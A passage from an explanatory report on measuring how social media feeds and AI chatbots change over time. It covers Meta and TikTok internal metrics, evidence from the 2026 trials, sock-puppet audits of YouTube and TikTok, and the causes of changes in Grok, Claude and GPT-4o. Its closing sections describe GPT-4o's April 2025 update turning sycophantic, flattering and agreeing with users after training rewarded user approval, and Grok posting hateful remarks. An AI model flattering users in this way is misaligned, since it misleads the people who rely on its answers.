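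Companies choose whether to publish their own surveys, so independent ones are also useful. The Neely Social Media Index, from the University of Southern California, surveys a panel of American adults about their experiences on many platforms, including whether anything there affected them badly in the past 28 days. It uses the same questions for every platform, so researchers can compare Facebook with X or TikTok. It does not cover children, and its researchers cannot see which ranking changes each respondent received.

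### How 0.1% and 19% can both be right

The widest gap between exposure rates and survey results became a legal issue. Meta said that 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views contained hate speech. In another internal survey, the Tracking Reach of Integrity Problems Survey, 19.3% of Instagram users and 17.6% of Facebook users reported witnessing hate speech or discrimination, according to Social Media Today's account of a complaint by 33 states.

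Most of this gap could come from counting people instead of views. If 10.5 views in 10,000 are hateful and a user sees 200 posts a week, the chance of seeing at least one hateful post is:

1 − (1 − 0.00105)²⁰⁰ ≈ 19%

That nearly matches the Instagram result, though partly by luck. The calculation assumes that hateful posts reach everyone equally, and many people see far more than 200 posts a week. The survey also used a broader definition, since users can reasonably call a post discriminatory even when Meta's rules allow it. The two figures therefore do not prove that Meta miscounted, but a reader given only one of them could get a very different impression of the platform from a reader given only the other.

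Tennessee made this argument in its own complaint, which accused Meta of using low prevalence figures to falsely portray Instagram as safe. According to Business News Orange County (2023), Meta told The New York Times that the other states' complaint relied on selective quotes.

### What TikTok measured

Lawsuits also exposed TikTok's internal measurements. When Kentucky sued the company in October 2024, faulty redactions let reporters at Kentucky Public Radio and NPR read passages meant to stay secret. According to NPR, TikTok had found that a user forms a habit after 260 videos, which can take less than 35 minutes to watch. Its research also linked compulsive use to anxiety and to a loss of analytical skills and empathy.

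TikTok tested a tool that prompts teenagers to stop after an hour. Average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. The company could measure overuse and see that the tool barely reduced it, yet one of its measures of the tool's success was whether press coverage improved public trust in TikTok.

Other passages gave "leakage" rates, the share of violating content that moderators failed to remove. The rate was 35.71% for content normalising paedophilia, 39.13% for physical abuse of minors and 100% for content fetishising minors. These rates are not comparable with prevalence, because they can be very high even if violating content makes up a tiny share of views. The percentages may come from small samples, since 5 out of 14 is 35.71% and 9 out of 23 is 39.13%. They still point to serious gaps in moderation that a low prevalence figure would not reveal. TikTok said the complaint used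 misleading quotes and took outdated documents out of context.

### Evidence from the 2026 trials

Trials in 2026 revealed more of what Meta had measured. *Instagram head confronted at N.M. trial* (Dinzeo and Swift, 2026) reports that internal emails shown in New Mexico in March put the number of daily victims of "inappropriate interactions with children" on Instagram at 500,000 in 2020. The public learned of this estimate more than five years late. The estimate is a count of people, which could not have been worked out from the shares of views that Meta published.

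The New Mexico jury had to decide whether Meta had misled users, including by failing to disclose the prevalence of content about teen suicide, according to Lee's *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children*. The jury found Meta liable and set a penalty of $375 million. A judge later ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and to file public compliance reports twice a year, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026).

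In August, a federal jury in Oakland, California, began hearing a case that four states brought against Meta. Arturo Béjar, who had worked on Instagram's well-being team and helped run its surveys, testified that internal studies found young users had harmful experiences far more often than Meta admitted, according to OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026). MLex (2026) reported that the states also showed jurors documents suggesting that teenagers were more likely than adults to see harmful content, and a 2023 chat in which staff complained that lawyers were removing safety information from material for Mosseri.

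The testimony suggested why measurements had led to so little action. Béjar said that Meta rewarded staff for raising meaningful social interactions and daily users, according to Insurance Journal's *Zuckerberg Did Not Make Child Safety a Priority at Meta* (2026). George Volichenko, a former data scientist at Instagram, described a proposal to turn on break reminders automatically for younger teenagers. His team knew that few people switch on optional features, but he said they did not get approval because "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable". Zuckerberg had set a similar condition for limiting reshares in 2020. *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature* (Ortutay, 2026) adds that Meta made the reminders the default for teenagers after it introduced separate teen accounts in 2024.

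Meta denied the states' claims. Its lawyer Paul Schmidt told the jury that the company had tried to address the risks to teenagers and had not deceived the public, according to Michigan Public's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026). Under cross-examination, Béjar agreed that his colleagues were capable but had solved none of the problems they worked on, which supports Meta's argument that the problems were hard. Mosseri objected to judging Instagram by one little-used feature when it had launched many.

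There is less evidence about YouTube's measurements. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube's owner, Google, liable for harm to a young woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child, and awarded her $6 million. A witness before the Senate Judiciary Committee (2026) later quoted an unsealed YouTube document about aspiring to create an "addictive" app, but with words missing just before "addictive". Even the full sentence would be evidence only of an aim, not of how much compulsive use YouTube had measured.

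On 26 August, before the Oakland jury had reached a verdict, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general for up to $17.1 billion without admitting wrongdoing. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that an independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data to check that it carries out the agreed changes. The public will get summaries of the auditor's findings, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), and most of the obligations last ten years.

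Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the full reports would probably stay confidential, so parents could not judge the data for themselves. Béjar wanted the settlement to require results as well as features. An auditor can confirm that Meta has switched on a time limit without finding out whether fewer teenagers are bullied or receive sexual advances. Béjar said that someone independent of Meta must measure the harm young people experience.

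## Auditing feeds from outside

People outside the companies can also measure feeds, often without asking permission. In a common method, the sock puppet audit, researchers create automated accounts that imitate users and record what the platform shows them. These audits show what a feed offers to someone who behaves in a particular way, but they don't directly measure how the feed affects people, because the accounts are bots.

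### Two accounts that differ in one way

In the simplest audit, researchers run two accounts at the same time and vary only one behaviour between them. They can then attribute a lasting difference between the feeds to that behaviour, as in an A/B test.

Researchers at Northeastern University used this design in 2026 to test the "Not Interested" button in TikTok's app. According to Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?*, they had new accounts watch more than 200 videos about cooking, fitness or sports betting, then made copies with the same watch history. One group of copies pressed the button on more videos about the topic, and the other group swiped past them. The button reduced the topic more than swiping did in three of five cooking tests, three of five fitness tests and four of five betting tests. When the accounts stopped pressing it, cooking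 videos in particular soon came back.

Ten wins out of fifteen is weak evidence by itself. If the button worked no better than swiping, each test would be a coin toss, and ten or more wins would happen about 15% of the time.

Every audit has to allow for chance, because two accounts that behave identically still get different feeds. Aarne (2022), in *Auditing TikTok's Recommender System with Sock Puppets*, points out that TikTok's A/B tests may put the two accounts on different versions of the ranking. Researchers therefore also compare identical accounts with each other. They treat a difference between accounts that behave differently as real only if it is clearly larger than the differences between identical accounts.

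Feeds can differ widely by chance. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) measured the similarity of two feeds by pairing videos from each and calculating what share of a pair's distinct hashtags appeared on both videos. For two accounts that behaved identically, the average was 10%. Across all the accounts with the same settings, it ranged from 2% to 28%. An auditor with one pair of accounts could easily mistake chance variation of that size for an effect.

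### Fifteen months of YouTube recommendations

To see how a feed changes over a year, auditors have to repeat the same measurement, preferably starting before the change. A pair of accounts run for a week covers too little time.

Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) audited YouTube's recommendations from outside in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*. They began in October 2018, three months before YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer conspiracy videos and other "borderline" content. Starting from the 250 most subscribed English-language channels, they followed recommendations from channel to channel until they had 12,000, then kept the 1,146 that carried news and information. Every day until February 2020, their program opened each channel's newest video and saved the first 20 videos that YouTube recommended to watch next. They analysed more than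 8 million recommendations from 15 months of data.

The researchers had too many videos to label by hand, so they trained a classifier on about 1,100 that they had sorted into conspiracy videos and others. It used each video's title, description, transcript and comments, with the wording of the comments carrying about half the weight. In a test on 340 new videos, 78% of the videos it flagged were conspiracy videos (its precision), and it flagged 86% of all the conspiracy videos (its recall). To allow for false alarms, the researchers weighted each flagged video by its probability of being a conspiracy video, so one with a probability of 0.7 counted as 0.7 of a video.

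The share of conspiracy videos among the recommendations peaked at almost 10% around the end of 2018. YouTube made its announcement on 25 January 2019. The share fell steadily from April to a low of 3% at the start of June, then rose again.

Faddoul and colleagues also calculated a version that gave more weight to recommendations beside popular videos, since more people see those. It peaked at 6%, fell to its lowest point in May 2019 and then climbed steadily. By the end of the study it was only 40% below its level at the announcement.

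YouTube said in June 2019 that its changes had cut viewing of borderline content from recommendations by 50%, and in December it raised the figure to 70%. Faddoul and colleagues called these claims "mostly consistent" with their data, and a fall from 10% to 3% is a 70% cut. But YouTube measured watch time, whereas they counted recommendations. The 70% also covered only recommendations from channels the viewer did not subscribe to, as Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*. The timing fits less well, because the outside measure that adjusted for popularity was rising during the months when YouTube's reported cut grew from 50% to 70%.

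The share had also reached an unusual high just before the announcement, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. But chance is unlikely to explain most of it, given the changes in individual channels. Ten channels that had supplied over 20% of the conspiracy recommendations before April 2019 later supplied less than 0.5%. Five others, including Fox News and the Science Channel, went from less than 0.5% to 25%. YouTube seems to have demoted particular channels, and channels that mixed conspiracy videos with ordinary ones took over part of their share.

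Faddoul and colleagues could not tell why the share rose again. They suggested that video makers had learned to evade the demotion, that YouTube was automating work it had first done by hand, or that it had relaxed its criteria because users were unhappy or watching less.

A classifier can also go out of date during a long study. Faddoul and colleagues found no recommended conspiracy videos about the new coronavirus in early 2020 and credited YouTube for this. However, a classifier trained on the vocabulary of older theories might have missed some videos about a new one.

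The program was not logged in and kept no cookies, so YouTube had no viewing history to draw on. The results describe only the recommendations given to users without a history. People who often watched conspiracy videos were probably recommended more of them, and Faddoul and colleagues could not say whether those personalized recommendations fell at the same pace. Their graph would have looked the same if YouTube had recommended fewer conspiracy videos only to users without a history.

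### The rabbit hole before 2019

Critics said that YouTube's recommendations led regular viewers down a "rabbit hole" of increasingly extreme videos. Most of the careful tests of this claim used recommendations from after YouTube had begun changing the system.

The critics' best-known evidence comes from *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019). The researchers collected more than 72 million comments on videos from 349 channels, many of which belonged to three political communities. The mildest was the "Intellectual Dark Web", made up of academics and podcasters who discuss subjects such as race and IQ. The "alt-lite" were right-wing activists who deny being white supremacists, and the "alt-right" were openly white supremacist. Of the users who commented only on the two milder groups' videos in 2017 and whom the researchers could still follow, about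 12% commented on an alt-right video the next year. Roughly 40% of the people who commented on alt-right videos in 2018 had earlier commented only on the milder groups' videos.

These comments go back to years before the 2019 change, but they don't show how people found the videos. To test the recommendations themselves, Ribeiro and colleagues simulated a viewer who follows five recommendations in a row, chosen at random. Starting from an alt-lite channel, the viewer came across an alt-right channel about once in 25 tries when following recommended channels and about once in 2,000 when following recommended videos. The researchers collected these recommendations without any viewing history between May and July 2019, after most of the decline that Faddoul and colleagues recorded. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that YouTube could have promoted alt-right content more widely in the past.

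*YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022) argues that audits without a viewing history probably underestimate the problem, because real users' choices affect what YouTube recommends next. Bots that first watch a set of videos come closer to a real user's experience.

Chen and colleagues studied real users instead. In the second half of 2020, 1,181 Americans installed a browser extension that recorded the videos they watched and the recommendations beside them. The researchers defined a rabbit hole by four conditions and applied them one after another.

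| Condition added at each step | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The user followed a recommendation to an "alternative" or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| That channel was of a more extreme type than the one before | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The user did not subscribe to it | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The user subscribed to no channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Most viewing of these channels came from a few people who sought them out, with 0.6% of participants accounting for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. Participants who had reported high levels of hostile sexism, most of them in a 2018 survey, watched more of both types. Still, 3% over a few months would be a great many people if that rate held for all YouTube users.

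In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) took Americans' viewing records from 2021 and 2022 and had four bots watch the same 60 videos that one person had watched. One bot then watched that person's next 60 videos, while the other three picked only from YouTube's recommendations, each by a different rule. Those three ended up with less partisan videos than the person chose, the opposite of what would be expected if the recommendations were drawing people towards extremes. The gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content.

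In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to watching moderate videos. Far-right recommendations nearly vanished from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos, though a few remained on the homepage for at least 90.

| Study | Date of the recommendations studied | Whose recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Faddoul and colleagues | October 2018 – February 2020 | A stranger's |
| Ribeiro and colleagues | May – July 2019 | A stranger's |
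| Chen and colleagues | July – December 2020 | Real users' |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues | Early 2023 | Bots' with real users' histories |

The two later studies are good evidence that YouTube was not pushing many people towards extremism by 2020 or in 2023, but they can't rule out that the earlier system did. Suppose YouTube's recommendations had drawn a man into far-right videos in 2017. By 2020 he might have subscribed to the channels, so Chen and colleagues would not have counted his visits as a rabbit hole. Hosseinmardi and colleagues would have treated his viewing as his own preference and found the recommendations milder than his taste.

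Both groups acknowledge the problem. Chen and colleagues say that people open to such videos may have subscribed before 2019, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues limit their conclusions to the years after the change because they know of no way to recreate the old YouTube. Some of the same researchers had earlier studied browsing records from 2016 to 2019. These showed that far-right videos had a steady audience and that viewers often reached them from other websites, but they did not include YouTube's recommendations. Only YouTube could test the old system on users like the man in the example, and only if it had kept a snapshot of the model and the data needed to run it.

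### Repeating an audit of TikTok

Even a well-documented audit may be hard to repeat. Mosnar and colleagues tried to reproduce two earlier sock puppet audits of TikTok, by Boeker and Urman (2022) and by Vombatkere and colleagues (2024). They wanted to know which actions most influenced a user's feed and whether this had changed.

The new audit ran in January and February 2025, more than three and a half years after Boeker and Urman's. Each test compared a control account with an account that differed from it in one way, such as its country, how long it watched certain videos, or whether it liked videos or followed creators. Both accounts scrolled through 250 videos in each of four sessions about a day apart.

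| | Earlier audits | 2025 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest signal | Following a creator | Watching a video for longer |
| Effect of watching longer | Little gain beyond 75% of the video | Strong gain from watching four times over |
| Hashtag similarity between identical accounts | 35% | 10% |

After the audit, the researchers used European data protection law to request TikTok's records on their bots. The watch histories matched what the bots had watched almost exactly, but most accounts had no record of their likes and follows. The same was true of ordinary accounts that used only TikTok's website, whereas likes and follows made in the phone app appeared as expected. The audit's results may therefore not mean that TikTok had started to give more weight to watching and less to following.

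The bots had clicked the buttons, but TikTok may never have used the clicks. Following accounts could therefore appear to have little effect on the feed in 2025 even if it still had a large effect for people using the app. Without the check, the researchers would have had no reason to doubt the result. The measured effects were also small. Watching randomly chosen videos for longer reduced the similarity between the two feeds by about two percentage points over the test.

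The work took about nine person-months. One of the earlier teams had published incomplete code, and the link to the other team's code no longer worked. TikTok's page structure changed several times during the audit and differed between countries, which broke the bots. TikTok banned five accounts towards the end and 15 more afterwards, and in Italy it banned them so quickly that the researchers had to give up. A regulator could not repeat the test every month under these conditions.

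The choice of measure also affected the findings. Accounts in different countries had far less similar feeds than accounts in the same country under a strict measure of shared hashtags. Under a looser measure, which counted two videos as similar if they had any hashtag in common, similarity was about 65% for accounts in different countries and 80–90% for accounts in the same country.

In 2021 the Wall Street Journal ran a TikTok bot that lingered on videos about depression, and after 36 minutes 93% of the videos it received were about depression. Aarne tried to repeat the test later that year and got two such videos in almost six hours. Aarne concluded that TikTok had probably changed its system in response to the Journal's report, and TikTok did announce in December 2021 that it was diversifying its recommendations. But Aarne ran the test only once, without a logged-in account, so TikTok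 may not have tailored its recommendations to what the bot watched.

### The audits of 2026

*Dynamics of algorithmic content amplification on TikTok* (2026), a more recent study using bots, again found strong personalization. The feed typically filled with videos matching a bot's interests within the first 200 videos the bot watched, and the variety of hashtags fell sharply as this happened. If Aarne's result reflected a real change at TikTok, the change does not seem to have lasted.

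KInIT, the Slovak institute where Mosnar and colleagues work, describes two other audits from its AI-Auditology project in *Audit execution and evaluation methods* (2026). In the first, bots took a side on vaccines, climate change, the flat-earth theory or US politics, and also showed an interest in cooking as a neutral topic. TikTok tended to steer the bots interested in misinformation-related topics towards cooking, but it reinforced an interest in US politics. It also generally recommended more videos that agreed with a bot's side. Averaging the results over all four topics would have hidden the difference between politics and the rest.

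The second audit tested how well a European ban on showing minors advertisements based on profiling worked on TikTok. Bots posing as minors and adults showed the same interests, such as fitness or beauty. TikTok did not appear to target minors with formal advertisements, but promotional videos by influencers and brands closely matched the minors' interests, especially when the makers had not disclosed that they were advertising. These videos matched the minors' interests much more closely than formal advertisements matched the adults'. An auditor who checked only for TikTok's "Ad" label would have concluded that the protection worked.

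Sample records from the two audits date from late 2025, before TikTok's American joint venture took over in January 2026 and promised to retrain the algorithm. KInIT has published the data and analysis code, so someone could repeat the first audit on American accounts and look for a difference. The comparison would have a baseline from before the takeover, though it would not prove that retraining caused any difference.

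### Records from real users

Bots use feeds differently from people. Aarne's bots watched for hours at a stretch and focused on one or two subjects, while a person may scroll for five minutes and be interested in dozens. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking people to donate records of their own feeds, as Chen and colleagues did with their extension.

The news organisation The Markup ran a project called Citizen Browser, which recorded what a representative panel of Americans saw on Facebook. Aarne writes that it found a polarized news landscape and also found Facebook recommending types of content that the company had said it did not recommend. The second finding needed no comparison group, because one well-documented recommendation of that kind was enough to disprove the company's claim.

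For *YouTube Regrets* (2021), the Mozilla Foundation had volunteers report recommended videos that they regretted watching. Such reports can uncover problems that no researcher thought to test for. But they depend on who volunteers and what bothers them, so a rise in reports may mean that the feed got worse or that the project attracted more worried people.

Donated records show what real people see in their feeds, but seldom why, because a feed also changes with its user's habits. Researchers can use bots to hold behaviour constant, and donated records to work out which behaviour is realistic. Hosseinmardi and colleagues combined some of the advantages of both methods by giving their bots real people's histories.

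Europeans can also request their data from a platform and pass it on to researchers. This data includes records of their phone use, which browser extensions miss. Mosnar and colleagues made the same kind of request for their bots' data. Researchers' own access to platform data is a separate legal matter.

### A sudden break on X

If outsiders have no bots or volunteers in place when a feed seems to change, they can still search public counts of views, likes and reposts for a sudden break, as Talaga and colleagues did with reactions to news on Facebook.

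In February 2023, shortly after Elon Musk bought Twitter, views of Musk's posts rose far above their normal range for about four days. *Cross-platform impact of social media algorithmic adjustments on public discourse* (2024) compares them with views of Joe Biden's posts, which showed no such rise. Musk's posts received more likes and replies in total, but people who saw them were no more likely to respond than before. One would expect this if Twitter had shown the posts to more people who were no more interested in them than earlier viewers.

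Graham and Andrejevic, two Australian media researchers, found a larger break around 13 July 2024. They compared Musk's account with those of other prominent users, and then Republican-leaning accounts with Democratic-leaning ones. According to The Independent, they analysed more than 56,000 posts. Graham later reported that after the break, views of Musk's posts rose by 138%, reposts by 238% and likes by 186%. These increases were far larger than those of the other accounts.

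On the same day, a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump and Musk endorsed Trump for president. Public interest in Musk's posts would have jumped however the feed ranked them. The comparison accounts help rule out a general surge in political activity, but not a surge of interest in Musk.

The 2023 test of responses per view can also be used here. If views grew to 2.38 times their old level and reposts to 3.38 times, reposts per view rose by about 42%, and the same calculation gives about 20% for likes. Unlike in 2023, people who saw the posts were more likely to respond, so greater enthusiasm probably explains part of the increase. Some of the extra reach may still have come from a ranking change, particularly one that showed the posts to Musk's sympathisers. Tech Policy Press' *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* rightly called the findings preliminary.

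Records of individual feeds would be better evidence than public totals. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) uses a sample of 376 users from shortly before Twitter became X. Accounts that Musk had interacted with reached about four more users per thousand through the algorithmic feed than otherwise similar accounts. This is more direct evidence of the ranking's effect, although Musk may have tended to interact with accounts that were already gaining attention.

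### What a continuous audit would need

Faddoul and colleagues could describe YouTube before its change only because they happened to have started three months earlier. An audit has to run continuously to be ready for an unannounced change, which means automating most of the work that took Mosnar and colleagues nine person-months.

AI-Auditology has built prototypes of the necessary tools for TikTok and YouTube Shorts. The researchers write each test as a list of steps, such as "watch and like videos about this topic", and keep it separate from the code that finds and clicks the buttons. When a platform redesigns its page, they repair only the code, so this year's results remain comparable with last year's.

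The bot also has to recognise its topic quickly, because TikTok treats even a few seconds spent on a short video as a sign of interest. KInIT's system transcribes the speech and uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 to check whether the transcript and the video's description match the bot's topic and opinion. In a trial on 350 videos, it identified the topic correctly in 95–98% of cases, depending on the topic, and the opinion in 90–100%.

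People need to check automated labels regularly. In a continuous audit, a model that labels this year's videos well may fail on next year's. KInIT compares a random sample of the labels with human judgements and improves the labelling if accuracy falls below a set level, for example 90%. In the advertising audit, the software and the human reviewers both struggled with political videos, including AI-generated satire and clips about Pakistani politics, so the researchers dropped the topic.

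When auditors replace the language model, they also need to run the new one on old material, much as Pinterest relabels old samples. KInIT's system saves descriptions and transcripts and takes a screenshot every second, so auditors could do this even after a video's owner has deleted it.

Auditors also need to monitor their bots. KInIT uses screenshots and logs to spot pop-ups, bans and buttons that have stopped working. But a screenshot of a successful click would not have revealed the problem that Mosnar and colleagues found, so auditors should also request the platform's records of what each account did.

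Researchers still have to create many of the accounts by hand, because platforms ask for phone numbers or set puzzles to keep bots out. They also need money for as long as the feed keeps changing. AI-Auditology, a 23-month project, was due to end in the summer of 2026.

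## How language models change after release

An auditor can test a chatbot by typing a question and reading the reply, without running bots that scroll through videos. But the reply depends on several parts of the system besides the trained model, and a provider can change any of them without changing the name users see.

| Part | What it does | Documented change |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Produce the model's predictions | GPT-4o, April 2025 |
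| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions in every conversation | Grok, May and July 2025 |
| Safety filters | Block some requests or answers | Grok, July 2025 |
| Tools | Let the model search the web or run programs | Grok, July 2025 |
| Routing | Sends each request to a particular model or server | Claude, August 2025 |
| Numerical precision | Sets how exactly the chips do the arithmetic | Claude, August 2025 |
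| Memory | Determines how much of the earlier conversation the model receives | Claude Code, March 2026 |
| Reasoning effort | Sets how long the model works before it answers | Claude Code, March 2026 |

### Instructions, filters and tools

The system prompt is the quickest part to change, because it is plain text and changing it requires no training. On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on X, began bringing up "white genocide" in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that at about 3.15 that morning someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific answer on a political topic.

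The fault lasted a few hours. xAI admitted that the change had bypassed its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the company promised to publish Grok's prompts so that the public could comment on every change, and to set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock.

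Two months later, those published prompts proved to be an incomplete record of Grok's instructions. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to PolitiFact. Grok then posted antisemitic remarks and invoked Hitler. xAI blamed a separate code change made on 7 July, which had restored withdrawn instructions and stayed live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The programmer Simon Willison searched the published history for one of the lines xAI blamed, about not being afraid to offend people, and could not find it.

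During the same incident, xAI said it had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). This was presumably a filter on Grok's output, which would change what users see even if the model wrote the same text as before.

Tools such as web search can change a model's answers without any action by the provider. In the week xAI released Grok 4, users asked the model for its surname. It has none, so it searched the web, and some searches found a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", which the model gave as its answer. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's account of the problem, which the company tried to fix by changing the prompt. The cause was new material on the web, much as a social media feed can change because its users start posting different things.

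### Routing and arithmetic

Three faults made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. Anthropic described them in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). The first began on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, a share that later reached 16%. Another fault put odd characters into some replies.

The third fault affected how the software picked tokens. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software usually keeps only the most likely tokens before it picks one. Anthropic was using a fast, approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and an error in the software that prepares code for Google's chips sometimes made that method return the wrong ones. Whether it failed depended on which other operations ran just before or after it, and on whether engineers had switched on debugging tools.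 The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic switched to an exact method and ran some other operations at higher precision.

Anthropic serves Claude on three types of hardware (InfoQ, *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, 2025). Two users of the same model snapshot can therefore get answers of different quality if their requests go to different chips.

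Anthropic opened an incident in early September, about four weeks after the first fault began. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the company thanked users for the detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs. Anthropic admitted that the faults had gone unnoticed internally for too long, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. The company explained that its tests missed the decline because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and that privacy controls limited what engineers could see of users' conversations.

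The first fault was so small that it would have been hard to catch in any case. A test of 1,000 questions would have run into a 0.8% routing error about eight times. Even if all eight answers were wrong as a result, the score would have fallen by only 0.8 percentage points, well within the test's error margin of about 2.5 points for a model that normally gets 80% right.

### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

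Anthropic's next account of this kind, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concerned its programming tool, Claude Code. Users had complained for about two months that the tool was getting worse. The update traced the complaints to three changes, none of which altered the model's parameters.

| Change | Live | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March – 7 April | 34 |
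| Bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March – 10 April | 15 |
| System prompt that capped the length of messages | 16 – 20 April | 4 |

Anthropic lowered the model's default reasoning effort because its reasoning sometimes ran so long that the screen appeared frozen. It explained the change to users inside the product. Many users disliked the result, but most stayed on the new default even after Anthropic added notices showing how to change it.

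The second change was meant to save money when someone returned to a session that had been idle for over an hour. The software should have cleared Claude's old reasoning once, but it kept clearing it on every later turn. As a result, Claude repeatedly lost the reasoning behind its earlier edits and seemed forgetful.

The new system prompt limited Claude to 25 words between actions and usually 100 words in a final answer. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. Anthropic ran a broader set of tests only after users complained, and one of those tests showed a 3% drop in performance.

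The three changes reached different users at different times, so their combined effect looked like a vague and inconsistent decline. Anthropic's staff often used other builds of the tool, and two unrelated experiments hid the memory bug from the engineers looking for it. A researcher who tested the same models through Anthropic's API, which connects developers' programs directly to the models, would have found nothing wrong, because the faults were in the software around the models. Willison (2026) observed that the complaints had been "grounded in real problems".

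One user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls, which are the model's requests to do things like read a file or run a command. She found that Claude had become more likely to edit code before studying it. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her report, but the symptoms in the two closely match. Few social media users have a comparable record of their feeds.

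### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and made five major updates over the following year, all under the same name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company develops an update and what went wrong with the last of the five.

Engineers test many small changes to the training process separately, then combine the successful ones in a single candidate model. They first train the candidate on examples of good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers. Reward signals score these answers on qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

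OpenAI decides how much each signal counts in training, much as Facebook sets its ranking weights. Facebook can reset a weight directly, but OpenAI's choice shapes the model's parameters, so undoing it means retraining the model or going back to an older one.

In the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

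The candidate did well in offline tests, which engineers run on fixed sets of questions before release. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

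OpenAI then ran A/B tests on a handful of candidates. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the answers of one called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The company's Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off.

Accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI overruled a specific warning, although its own account suggests little more than a bad feeling. Either way, OpenAI launched HH because the users who tried it had liked it.

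| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | The rollout is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the model is misbehaving and changes the system prompt that night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its detailed account |

The new prompt reduced the flattery within hours, while engineers prepared to restore the old parameters, which took longer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had posted on launch day that the company had updated GPT-4o and improved its "intelligence and personality", but users knew at most that something had changed. OpenAI later admitted that it had not proactively announced the update and that its release notes contained too little detail.

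The episode resembles Facebook's Meaningful Social Interactions change of 2018. In both cases, the company gave more weight to evidence that users approved than to the doubts of its own specialists, though OpenAI's specialists spoke up before the launch and Facebook's mostly after it. OpenAI began removing its update three days after completing the rollout, while Facebook took more than two years to make its first well-supported fix.

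OpenAI could act so quickly partly because the fault was easy to see. A single reply could show it. When a user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", for example, ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential. Anyone could post such a reply, and others could ask the model the same question. The update also reached everyone within two days, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so the change from the previous week was sharp. On Facebook, however, no single post could show that a formula was favouring quarrels, and publishers adapted to it over months.

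In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Removing one update did not fix the wider problem. Experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy affected the whole industry and that fully solving it would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

### The harms that took longer

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to GG, a version it had released in late March. GG was also too flattering. It was one of the last couple of updates, which Altman acknowledged had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y". But GG was better than earlier versions at mathematics, science and coding, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains.

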